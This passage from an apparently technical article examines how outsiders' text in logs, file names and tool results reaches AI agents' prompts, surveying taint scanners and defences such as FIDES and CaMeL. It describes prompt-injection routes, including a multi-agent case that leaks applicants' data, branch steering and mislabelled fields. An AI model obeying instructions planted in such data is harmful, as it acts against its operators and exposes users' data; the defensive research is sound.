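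| Line | Database tracked | Database trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `browser` is tainted | `browser` is tainted |
| 2 | `status` is clean | `status` is clean |
| 3 | The browser column is tainted, and the status column is clean | Tracking ends |
| 4 | `row.browser` is tainted, and `row.status` is clean | All of `row` is clean |
| 5 | `prompt` is tainted | `prompt` is clean |
| 6 | Alert | No alert |

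The second analysis correctly raises no alert at line 3, because saving a browser name is safe if the program sends it to the database as a value and not as part of a command. The error is at line 4, where the program loads the same text and the analysis treats it as new data with a trustworthy origin. An engineer reading only the second function could easily make the same mistake, since nothing in it shows that the text came from a visitor.

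### Why scanners trust the database

The problem is older than language models. In *STaint*, a paper on PHP web applications, Ji, Cao and He (2025) use the term "second-order vulnerabilities" for cases in which a program stores a user's input in a database and later retrieves it in a different setting. Stored cross-site scripting is a familiar example. Ji et al. note that existing static tools have trouble even recognising which functions access a database, partly because programmers write their own.

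CodeQL groups its sources into "threat models". According to GitHub's documentation, only the "remote" group, which covers network requests and responses, is on by default. Database reads, local files and environment variables belong to a "local" group. GitHub's *Analyzing your code with CodeQL queries* tells users to turn on this group if they consider such data a possible source of taint.

Under this default, error reports that an assistant fetches from an outside service such as Sentry would count as untrusted because they come over the network, provided CodeQL has a description of the library that fetched them. If the company first copies the same reports into its own database, CodeQL would treat the text as trusted.

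Perl has a similar gap. Its taint mode marks what a program reads from files, but DBI, the standard Perl library for databases, leaves retrieved values unmarked unless the programmer sets an option. Both defaults are understandable. Most of the railway's database holds timetables and ticket prices that its own staff entered, so marking all of it would produce alerts for every page that displays a departure time.

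Some vendors have started to define sources differently. Snyk (2026), which sells a competing scanner, announced in August that it now treats data read through Spring Data, a common Java database library, as a source. That rule covers the railway's header, but also every timetable entry.

A better approach is to connect each column that a program writes to the places that read it, as the first analysis in the table does. This is feasible when the code names its columns explicitly. It is much harder when the assistant writes its own database queries, as many do, because the assistant then chooses the columns while the program runs, and that choice isn't in the code.

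### A log line with two authors

Ordinary taint analysis can often treat a request as a unit, because an untrusted visitor wrote nearly all of it. A log entry mixes the visitor's text with facts that the server measured, so the analysis has to track individual fields to be useful. Tainting the whole entry means that a prompt containing only the number of errors per hour raises the same alert as one containing browser names, while tainting none of it means that the analysis misses instructions a visitor has put in the browser name.

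Static tools can tell tainted fields from untainted ones reasonably well while the fields have separate names, like `row.status` and `row.browser` in the example. They lose this distinction once a program joins the fields into one line of text, because the analysis treats the line as a single variable with a single mark. If another program later splits the line back into fields, every field will be marked as tainted, including the status code that the server supplied itself.

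A dynamic analysis can avoid this by marking individual characters, so that the visitor's part of a log line stays marked as it moves through the program. But those marks normally exist only in the memory of one running program, so they are lost when the program writes the line to a file.

File names pose a similar problem. The code editors in Tenable's tests put a list of file names in the prompt. A taint analysis that treats file contents as untrusted might still treat the names as trusted. It can find the path from a name to the prompt only if someone has marked file names as a source.

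### Routes that no single program contains

The small example put everything in one program, but in practice the railway's web server, log collector, log store and assistant would be four pieces of software, probably in several programming languages and from different makers. A line in Apache's configuration file determines whether it logs the User-Agent header. A scanner that reads the assistant's code will find a call to a log store that returns some text, but it won't find that line or the header.

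A crude fix is to declare everything the log store returns a source, which CodeQL lets users do. This restores the missing alert but causes overtainting. A more basic drawback is that someone must already know that strangers can write to the log store, and a company that knows this might not need a scanner to find the risk.

Agents add a difficulty of their own. The program around an agent usually contains a loop that runs whatever tool the model has requested and adds the result to the next prompt:

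```
result = run_tool(model_request)
messages.append(result)
```

These two lines handle the results of every tool the agent has. The model chooses which tool to call at run time, so the code doesn't show whether the next result will be a stranger's error report or today's date. A static analysis has to taint all tool results or none. In Agentjacking, the false report would have arrived over a connection that the developer had set up outside the agent's code, then entered the prompt through a general-purpose loop like this one.

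Some of the documented routes are much shorter. Cline's triage workflow copied the issue title into the prompt within a single file, which also showed where the title came from. An automated search can find that pattern easily, and Wang, Hou and colleagues used one to count exploitable workflows on GitHub. The routes through logs are longer, and no comparable count exists for them.

### GitHub's queries for prompts

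CodeQL searches programs for flaws using "queries", each written for one kind of flaw. In July 2026, GitHub's release note for CodeQL 2.26.0 announced a query that looks for untrusted values flowing into a model's system prompt. It covers JavaScript and TypeScript programs that use libraries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. According to the help page, GitHub's *System prompt injection*, the query also looks for untrusted values flowing into tool descriptions, because a model treats those descriptions as the developer's words. The page gives the flaw a severity of 7.8 and rates the query's precision as high.

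GitHub recommends two repairs. A developer can check the value against a fixed list, which works as a real sanitiser, or move it into a message with the user role, after which this query raises no alert.

The second repair makes sense for a chatbot whose visitor types a persona for it to adopt, since the visitor is the user. It is poor advice for logs because it gives a stranger's browser name the same authority as the engineer's instructions. This query would not flag the simplest design that Pandey and Bhujang tested, which handled log fields this way.

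GitHub has a separate query for user messages. The CodeQL contributor BazookaMusic proposed both queries for JavaScript in *[Javascript] Prompt Injection queries* (2026), and expected the one for user messages to produce many false alarms, because putting a user's words in a user message is often the purpose of the program. Its low precision rating keeps it out of the standard sets that most projects run, so developers have to seek out the query that best matches the path from a metadata field to a prompt.

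The query also treats a prompt as safe if the program sends it through OpenAI's guardrails library, which uses a model to look for attacks. BazookaMusic acknowledges that the guardrails could be misconfigured or unrelated to a particular attack, but defends the choice as a reasonable mitigation. The query does not make this exception for system prompts, because guardrails are not deterministic. The stricter rule seems right for both, since a filter that stops most attacks can still let some through in code that the scanner doesn't flag.

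### Eighty-six alerts

In *Prompt injection detection for python*, BazookaMusic (2026) proposed Python versions of both queries in June and published the results of a trial on public projects in July. The queries raised 86 alerts, 83 of them for user messages. Claude Opus read the code behind each alert and judged 84 to be true. Of the other two, one was a real flow that a strict format check made harmless, and one was false because CodeQL had confused two unrelated classes called GPT, a typical mistake for static analysis.

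A false alarm rate of about 1 percent would be excellent for a security scanner, but Claude counted an alert as true whenever untrusted text reached the prompt, even if the developer intended it to. More than half of the alerts started in a text box where users type a question or request, mostly in small demonstration programs. One collection of demonstrations produced 38 alerts, and a research assistant produced another 17, all from the same search request. The trial shows that CodeQL traces text to prompts accurately, but it provides little evidence about how many of those prompts are dangerous.

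In the two most interesting alerts, CodeQL followed text into a database and out again to a prompt. Both concern PostHog, a product analytics company whose software can interview people by voice. An outside service sends PostHog a transcript of each interview, the program saves it in a database, and another part of the program later puts it in a prompt. CodeQL could probably follow the interviewee's words through the database because PostHog's code reads and writes it using a library that represents each table as an object, with named fields that an analysis can match up.

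This path is the same as in the railway case, except that the text comes from speech instead of a browser name. It shows that a scanner can follow text through storage when both ends of the path are in the same codebase. None of the published alerts starts from a browser name, a file name or a log. The trial also had no list of known flaws to check against, so it can't show how many paths the queries missed.

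GitHub's prompt queries trace data only as far as the prompt. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeQL and Semgrep, another popular scanner, treat a model's output as opaque and never as a source of untrusted data, so they cannot follow a path through a model to a shell command. *Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps* (Sen and Liu, 2026) proposes static taint analysis for programs in which one user's data might reach another user. This analysis also treats the model as a black box, and the paper suggests testing the running program to refine the results.

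### Starting again at the model's output

Other researchers trace data from the model's output onward. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) sums up this work as treating language models as a new source of untrusted input for sinks that software already had. A program that runs whatever code a model writes has the same flaw as one that runs whatever code a visitor types, and researchers can look for it with the same kind of analysis.

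The largest study of this kind is *TaintP2X*, which He, Wang and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026. Their tool analyzes only Python code. It starts with 97 functions that return a model's answer, from providers such as OpenAI and intermediate libraries such as LangChain, and uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to find wrappers that developers have written around them. It then traces the answers to 236 sinks that run code, open files, query databases or make network requests.

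He and colleagues compared it with two earlier tools on 35 known flaws. LLMSmith combines lightweight static analysis with attacks on the running application, and its makers had tested it on 11 frameworks and 50 applications. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* introduced the other tool, AgentFuzz, at a security conference in 2025. AgentFuzz repeatedly runs an agent with model-generated prompts and uses feedback from each run to choose and alter the next ones. Its makers had tested it on 20 applications. The table shows how many flaws each tool could analyse and what it found.

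| Kind of flaw | Known flaws | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz | TaintP2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code or commands | 22 | 17 of 22 | 3 of 4 | 18 of 22 |
| Database queries | 7 | none analysed | 3 of 3 | 4 of 7 |
| Reading or writing files | 4 | none analysed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Network requests | 2 | none analysed | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 35 | 17 of 22 | 7 of 12 | 27 of 35 |

The headline result is 27 flaws against 17 and 7. Most of that lead comes from coverage. On flaws that run code, LLMSmith did almost as well as the newer tool, and AgentFuzz found two flaws that TaintP2X missed. Still, coverage matters to anyone with thousands of programs to check, and setting up each one so that it runs is slow work that a static tool avoids. (He and colleagues built one of the three tools, and they chose half of the test cases.)

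They then ran TaintP2X on 4,772 public projects with at least 50 stars on GitHub. Taint tracking, including the extra functions that DeepSeek-V3 had found, produced 263 candidates, 95 real and 168 false. DeepSeek-V3 then reviewed the candidates to rule out those where no outsider could affect the prompt or where a sanitiser worked. This left 114 alerts, 78 real and 36 false, so about a third were still wrong. The figures are not fully consistent. The review appears to have removed 17 real findings, but the paper counts only four as missed, and elsewhere reports 101 paths in 75 projects. He and colleagues reported 40 problems to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by the time of publication.

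Some false alarms came from protections that take effect only while the program runs, and others from calls that safely start another program. Both are common problems in static analysis and have little to do with language models.

A real finding in an add-on for the image generator ComfyUI illustrates the trouble with sanitisers. The add-on checked model-written code against a list of forbidden functions before running it. The list had gaps, so a prompt could lead the model to write code that passed the check and still created a file on the computer. A simple taint analysis might remove the mark because the checking function has "sanitize" in its name. TaintP2X uses DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether such a function works as its name suggests. This helps, but which alerts reach the developer then depends on a language model's judgement.

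TaintP2X does little to trace how data reaches the prompt. It drops a candidate if the developer wrote the entire prompt in advance, and otherwise treats the prompt as something an attacker may be able to change. For the railway, it could report that the assistant's answer reaches a shell command, but not that the danger came from a browser name or that dropping one column would remove it.

### The ordinary code on either side

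Taint analysis carries over well to the part of the path after the model. Security engineers have dealt with the sinks there for decades, and most have sanitisers that work, such as parameterised queries and fixed lists of permitted commands, so the analysis needs only a new list of sources. Its alerts are most useful when a developer has passed a model's answer to a dangerous function without thinking of it as untrusted. They are less useful for a coding agent like the one in Cline's triage job, because its owners had deliberately allowed it to run any command and already knew about the path that a scanner would correctly report.

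Taint analysis can trace a field's path to the model within one program, but it becomes unreliable at each database, log file or network connection that nobody has described to it. Its alerts are also less useful here, because a security assistant has to read text from strangers, so the path from a log to its prompt is supposed to exist. The only fixes a scanner can suggest are removing the text or restricting it to fixed values. The results are better used as an inventory of which fields written by outsiders reach which prompts. Most companies would learn something new from that inventory, including which columns they could drop.

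It is not known how complete such an inventory would be, because all 35 known flaws in the TaintP2X comparison concern what happens to a model's output. A comparable test for the input side should not be hard to build. For example, Theia is open source, and its versions before 1.71.0 contain a documented path from file names to a prompt, so a scanner could be run on one of those versions to see whether it finds the path.

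## Can provenance be tracked through the model to the actions it takes?

Nobody can reliably tell which words in a prompt led a model to choose an action, but the software around the model can keep outsiders' text away from the part of the system that chooses actions, or block an action that such text may have influenced. FIDES and CaMeL, which researchers at Microsoft and Google DeepMind described in 2025, both work this way. If the data is labeled correctly, they can guarantee that an instruction in a log won't trigger a protected action. Agents complete fewer tasks under these rules, and neither system prevents a hostile log entry from making a summary wrong.

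### Why untrusted labels spread

Taint analysis can follow data through code because each line shows which values it uses. A model computes each word of its answer from the whole prompt, so any part of the answer may depend on any part of the prompt. The safe rule is therefore to give the answer the lowest integrity label in the prompt, where an integrity label records how far the data's origin can be trusted. Under this rule, one untrusted field makes the whole answer untrusted.

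Suppose that 1 percent of the entries in a log contain outsiders' text and that an application puts a random batch of them in a prompt. The chance that the batch includes at least one such entry rises quickly with its size:

```
10 entries:    1 − 0.99^10   ≈ 10%
100 entries:   1 − 0.99^100  ≈ 63%
500 entries:   1 − 0.99^500  ≈ 99%
```

This spread of untrusted labels is called label creep. It is worse with web server logs, because almost every line contains a browser name supplied by a visitor, so reading a single line usually makes the prompt untrusted. The agent keeps what it has read in its conversation, so the prompt stays untrusted for the rest of the task. If the agent may restart a server only when its prompt is trusted, it can no longer do so after one log search, even if the engineer asked for the restart.

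### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system designed to limit label creep by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation until the agent needs it. The software around each tool labels every field the tool returns. If a field's label is lower than the conversation's, FIDES stores the field in a variable and gives the planner, the model that chooses the actions, only the variable's name.

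The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or send it to a quarantined model that has no tools, much as in the two-model design of Jacob and colleagues. The quarantined model's answer is stored in another untrusted variable. If the planner has to read the text itself, it can open the variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted.

Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the company's policy. It checks the labels on the conversation in which the planner chose the call and on each argument. A policy for sending messages, for example, might require that the decision to send and the recipient be trusted but allow untrusted text in the body.

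FIDES also labels each piece of data for confidentiality by recording who may read it. An agent can send data to a group only if everyone in the group may read it. This rule limits what an injected instruction can leak, but it doesn't stop the instruction from working.

### The timetable failure under FIDES

Suppose that the railway's engineer asks a FIDES agent to find out why the timetable page is failing, open a ticket and fix the problem. The agent searches the log, and the planner receives entries like this one:

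```
time=02:41:07 status=500 address=198.51.100.23 browser=#search_1.browser
```

The server supplied the time, status and address, so they are trusted. The remark about minding the gap is in the variable, where the planner can't read it. The planner has the quarantined model find what the failing browsers have in common. The answer, that they are all PondSkater 2.2, goes into a new variable.

The table shows what the agent could do next if the company allows untrusted text in the body of a ticket but nowhere else.

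| Action | Has the planner read visitors' text? | Untrusted arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket containing the finding | No | The ticket's body | Allowed |
| Block an address that the quarantined model picked out | No | The address | Blocked |
| Block an address copied from the server's own column | No | None | Allowed |
| Open the variable, then restart the server | Yes | None | Blocked |

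The engineer gets a correct ticket, and no wording in the browser name could have made the agent restart the server. But the rules check where information came from, not whether an action is sensible, so they would let the agent block the address of a passenger who had merely used a new browser.

An outsider can also have some influence through trusted fields. A visitor can't write the status code, but can produce errors by sending requests that the server can't handle. If the agent restarts the server whenever it counts 40 errors, a visitor can cause a restart without writing an instruction.

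The planner may need only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether one browser version accounts for all the failures. FIDES lets it get that answer from the quarantined model, and a policy can accept the answer as a basis for action. As in Jacob and colleagues' design, the answer can't contain an instruction, though it can still be wrong. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested.

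### What FIDES guarantees, and what it costs

The guarantee covers direct flows of data and does not depend on the planner recognising an attack. It assumes that the user, the tools and the labels are trustworthy. An attacker who can watch the agent's actions may still learn something from which tools it calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out most useful work.

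Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks placed in the data. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, none succeeded by their count. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, which they rejected after inspection.

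The next table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with labels and policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The middle column shows the effect of label creep, which is severe everywhere except in travel, where the policy let most tools run even when untrusted data had influenced the call. FIDES recovers part of the loss but averages only 50 percent over the four groups, compared with 84 percent for the unprotected agent. Some failures are intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. Others happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or opened data it didn't need. OpenAI's o1,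 a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent.

Log investigations are probably among the harder cases, because the right action depends on what the log contains. Only 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks depend on data in this way, compared with 44 percent of its banking tasks.

### CaMeL

CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the railway, the program might look like this:

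```
failures = search_logs(path="/timetable", status=500)
finding  = ask_reader("Do these share one browser version?", failures)
if not finding.shared:
    restart_server()
create_ticket(title="Timetable errors", body=finding.version)
```

An interpreter then runs the program. `ask_reader` calls a quarantined model, which reads the browser names but has no tools. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the capabilities of the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

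A hostile browser name could make the reader return the wrong answer, and the program might then restart the server needlessly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering". The attacker can influence which branch the program takes, but can't add an action that the privileged model didn't write, such as sending the log to a stranger.

The privileged model also can't change the plan after the search. If the log points to an expired certificate, a CaMeL program can only follow the branches it already has. A FIDES planner can open the variable and investigate, but doing so makes the conversation untrusted.

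Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) formalize this kind of protection in *The LLMbda Calculus*. In their model of an agent, changes to untrusted data can't influence any value that passes a test for being trusted. They also found that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't fully provide this protection because it can miss implicit flows. For example, suppose a program sets `severity` to "low" and changes it to "high" if the reader finds an attack. If a hostile entry causes the reader to miss the attack, the change never happens, and "low" can keep its trusted label even though an outsider in effect chose it.

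*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that Python's flexibility makes strong guarantees about information flow difficult. It still describes CaMeL as well suited to companies that can't retrain their models, since the protection is in the surrounding software.

Checking calls one at a time also can't reveal that an agent has left something out. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, and one unsafe plan to break each rule. A simplified CaMeL caught only the plan that passed an address from the reader's output to a blocking tool. It missed plans that isolated a computer without approval, left a ticket open or never isolated the computer. Their own system, CaMeLoT, caught all seven by checking every path through the plan before running it.

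The comparison is lopsided because the rules were designed to go beyond what CaMeL can express. But it is relevant to logs, since an intruder often wants the defenders to do nothing. CaMeLoT can verify that a plan contains a step, but not that the reader's finding is true. A rule requiring every investigation to end with isolating the computer would also isolate computers after false alarms.

CaMeL also makes an agent less useful. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, it completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. It refused at least 17, and in another 22 the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted.

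### One agent's data, another agent's instructions

If the railway's ticket goes to a second agent, the label has to go with it. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, showed what can happen when the label is lost. They built a system in which a coordinating agent gave work to a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator correctly handled the text as data, but then included it in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the coordinator as its user, so it planned an extra email that sent job applicants' details to an outside address.

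Every agent followed its own rules, but the text gained authority because one agent passed it to another in an ordinary sentence. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this by giving each request separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached to the data.

This design was tested with five models on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents. Attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9 percent of attempts without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and zero percent with the two channels.

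In a separate test of usefulness on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The two channels reduced it by about 3 points more on average. No policies were set on the data, so all of this loss came from restricting how agents plan and communicate. In some runs, an agent couldn't find the requested records and returned similar ones, and the program continued because it had no check for this.

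### Estimating which inputs mattered

Another way to reduce label creep is to pass on only the labels of inputs that affected the answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that estimates which parts of the prompt influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those parts alone. If 99 of 100 log entries are trusted and the untrusted one is irrelevant, the new answer can have a trusted label.

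The new answer can't copy words from an entry that the model didn't receive the second time, so its label is sound in that respect. But the entries were chosen by analyzing the full batch, including the untrusted entry, and that analysis is an estimate. RTBAS, a system mentioned in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), makes similar estimates from the model's attention (how strongly it weighs each part of the prompt) or by asking another model.

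Selective propagation would not help the railway much. All the failing requests came from PondSkater, so the visitors' text was the part that mattered, and the answer would rightly stay untrusted. The method helps when untrusted text is in the prompt by accident.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which audits the record of an agent's run after it has finished and estimates whether text from an untrusted source influenced a sensitive action. It first searches for the text itself, using unique codes it added to the source, then shared wording and similar meaning. If that finds nothing, it uses a model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action if the source had contained something neutral. It also saves labels alongside the agent's stored notes, so it can connect an action to a document the agent read days earlier.

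Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios, half of which contained such a flow. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Their version of FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison isn't quite fair, because FIDES is meant to block risky actions, not to work out afterwards what caused them. FIDES also raised no alerts on four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. This may reflect how the researchers connected it.

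NeuroTaint's false alarm rate of 8 percent could be a problem in practice. If ten runs in 10,000 contained a real flow, an auditor with the same error rates would catch about nine of them and raise roughly 800 false alarms. The number of false alarms might be lower in practice, since most of NeuroTaint's came from scenarios designed to be confusing. When a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed NeuroTaint's alerts, the combination caught 89.5 percent of the flows with no false alarms.

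These results are estimates, and the question about neutral text only collects a model's opinion of what another model would have done. The audit also comes too late to prevent harm, but it could help an investigator find which log entry led to an action if the record is intact. Wang and colleagues found that few agent systems report any protection against tampering with their records. They also distinguish influence from support, since a false log entry can cause a decision without justifying it.

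### Labels in tool results

FIDES and CaMeL can use a label only if something supplies it. The railway's log store could supply one, because it still has the browser name in a separate column.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects many agents to such stores, has four standard hints about a tool: whether it only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it deals with the outside world. These hints describe the tool, so they cannot mark one field in a result as text written by a stranger.

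In November 2025, Sam Morrow of GitHub proposed in SEP-1913 to add labels to the data itself. According to a summary in *SEP-1862*, the discussion thread of a related proposal, the labels would record where data came from and whether it was private, sensitive or possibly malicious. Sensitivity markers would persist through an agent's session. A server could label each item in a mixed result, such as a list of search results. For a log, the railway would need a label on each field of an entry, as in FIDES, rather than one label for the whole entry.

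Adoption has been slow. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, counted five open proposals for new annotations in March, when SEP-1913 was still a draft. It is unclear whether the draft has advanced since. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether labels on tool responses are worth adding, but its recommendations are not binding. The contributor kapil8811 has submitted an experimental Python library for SEP-1913. Existing hints are often missing, and Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* notes that the programs receiving them vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

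Hungerford and colleagues explain that the MCP specification instructs these programs to treat every hint as untrusted unless they have a reason to trust the server, because a malicious server could label its own text as safe. This matters less for metadata fields, where the server is usually honest and only the text is malicious. In Agentjacking, for example, Sentry had no reason to lie about which parts of an error report a stranger could write. With a standard label, Sentry could have passed that information on in a form the agent's software could enforce.

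### Is the protection worth the lost tasks?

Supporters of these systems argue that enforcing rules at the tool call does not require trusting the model to resist attacks, because an attacker can rewrite an instruction thousands of times without changing its label. Kolluri and colleagues contrast this approach with defences that depend on the model's behaviour, such as the 12 that Nasr and colleagues defeated with adapted attacks.

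Sources disagree on how much the protection reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, while Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for such systems at up to 30 percent on AgentDojo. Results from Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that the loss shrinks with better models but remains noticeable.

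The measured benefit also shrinks. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues without CaMeL, all 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 failed, and 1.5 percent of those on Claude Fable 5 succeeded. These figures alone would not justify using CaMeL with GPT-5.5, but the tests used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the zero as general resistance. The main reason to use CaMeL is to defend against attackers who adapt, like the trained ones in Anthropic's tests.

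A more serious objection is that a field can be labelled wrongly without anyone noticing. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. That is reasonable for a benchmark, where the attacks are known in advance, but a company doesn't know which fields attackers will use. An administrator might well have labelled Windows user names or file names as trusted before researchers showed that both could carry instructions, and FIDES would then have passed them to the planner.

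Kolluri and colleagues had to make a similar choice for a browser agent, and they marked forum posts and issue descriptions as untrusted and everything else on the page as trusted. On a shop's website, the same rule would be safe only if somebody remembered to mark the alternative text of customers' pictures as untrusted too, because customers can write it.

For logs, the most important objection is that text can do harm without any tool call. The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested treats an answer to the user as harmless. They acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. They also did not count an attack as a real success if it changed an agent's text but not its actions. The false addresses in the SpiderLabs tests and the missing break-ins in Pandey and Bhujang's study would therefore not count as failures of FIDES.

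Showing the label to the reader would be more useful than a policy requiring every answer to be trusted, which would prevent the assistant from reporting anything about a visitor's browser. The railway's assistant could mark the sentence naming PondSkater as based on text from visitors, and the engineer could check that sentence against the log. This wouldn't help with an omission, since there would be no sentence to mark.

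### Fewer permissions, and people who approve

A company can avoid much of this machinery by giving the agent less power. If the railway's assistant can only search logs and answer questions, no text in a browser name can make it restart a server. The company doesn't need to label any fields, and the assistant still has everything it needs to explain errors. A wrong answer can still mislead the engineer, but that is also true under FIDES.

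The limit has to come from outside the model to be dependable. In AgentDojo's "tool filter" defence, a model reads the user's request and removes unnecessary tools before the agent sees any data. In tests by Costa and colleagues, this defence reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20, slightly fewer than succeeded against FIDES without its policy checks. The remaining attacks presumably used tools the task needed. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes ClawGuard, which goes further by checking the arguments of each call against rules the user has confirmed for the session.

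Fixed limits stop working when one agent has to read outsiders' text and then act. Saxton's program, which blocks risky tools once an agent has read a web page, in effect gives the whole conversation a single label. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the ordinary agent with labels and a policy followed much the same rule and completed only 20 percent of the messaging tasks.

Many companies ask a person to approve such actions instead. Kolluri and colleagues argue that label systems should be compared with this practice, because an agent that asks before every important action isn't really working alone. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals over all the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8, with similar completion rates. Labels make an agent less useful than one that acts freely, but they save work compared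 with constant approval requests.

Their own system, Prudentia, gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can avoid unnecessary requests. Prudentia completed 59.1 percent of tasks without human involvement, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 24.3 percent for the ordinary agent. On a test in which agents commented or voted on web pages containing attacks, it needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Those tasks suited it well because the agent never had to read the untrusted posts to know what to do.

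Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can read it once and declare it trustworthy, and the agent then does all ten without asking again. But if the user overlooks an instruction in the email, nobody will review the actions that follow from it.

These results assume that people approve the right actions and reject the harmful ones. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that frequent requests lead people to approve without much thought, so an agent that asks less often may get more careful answers. They suggest that each request show where the data came from, using labels an attacker can't change.

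Endorsement suits a short email better than a log, because a person vouching for 500 entries would have to do the reading that the assistant was supposed to save them. For the railway, it would be easier for the assistant to propose a restart and the engineer to approve that one action after checking the failing requests directly in the log.
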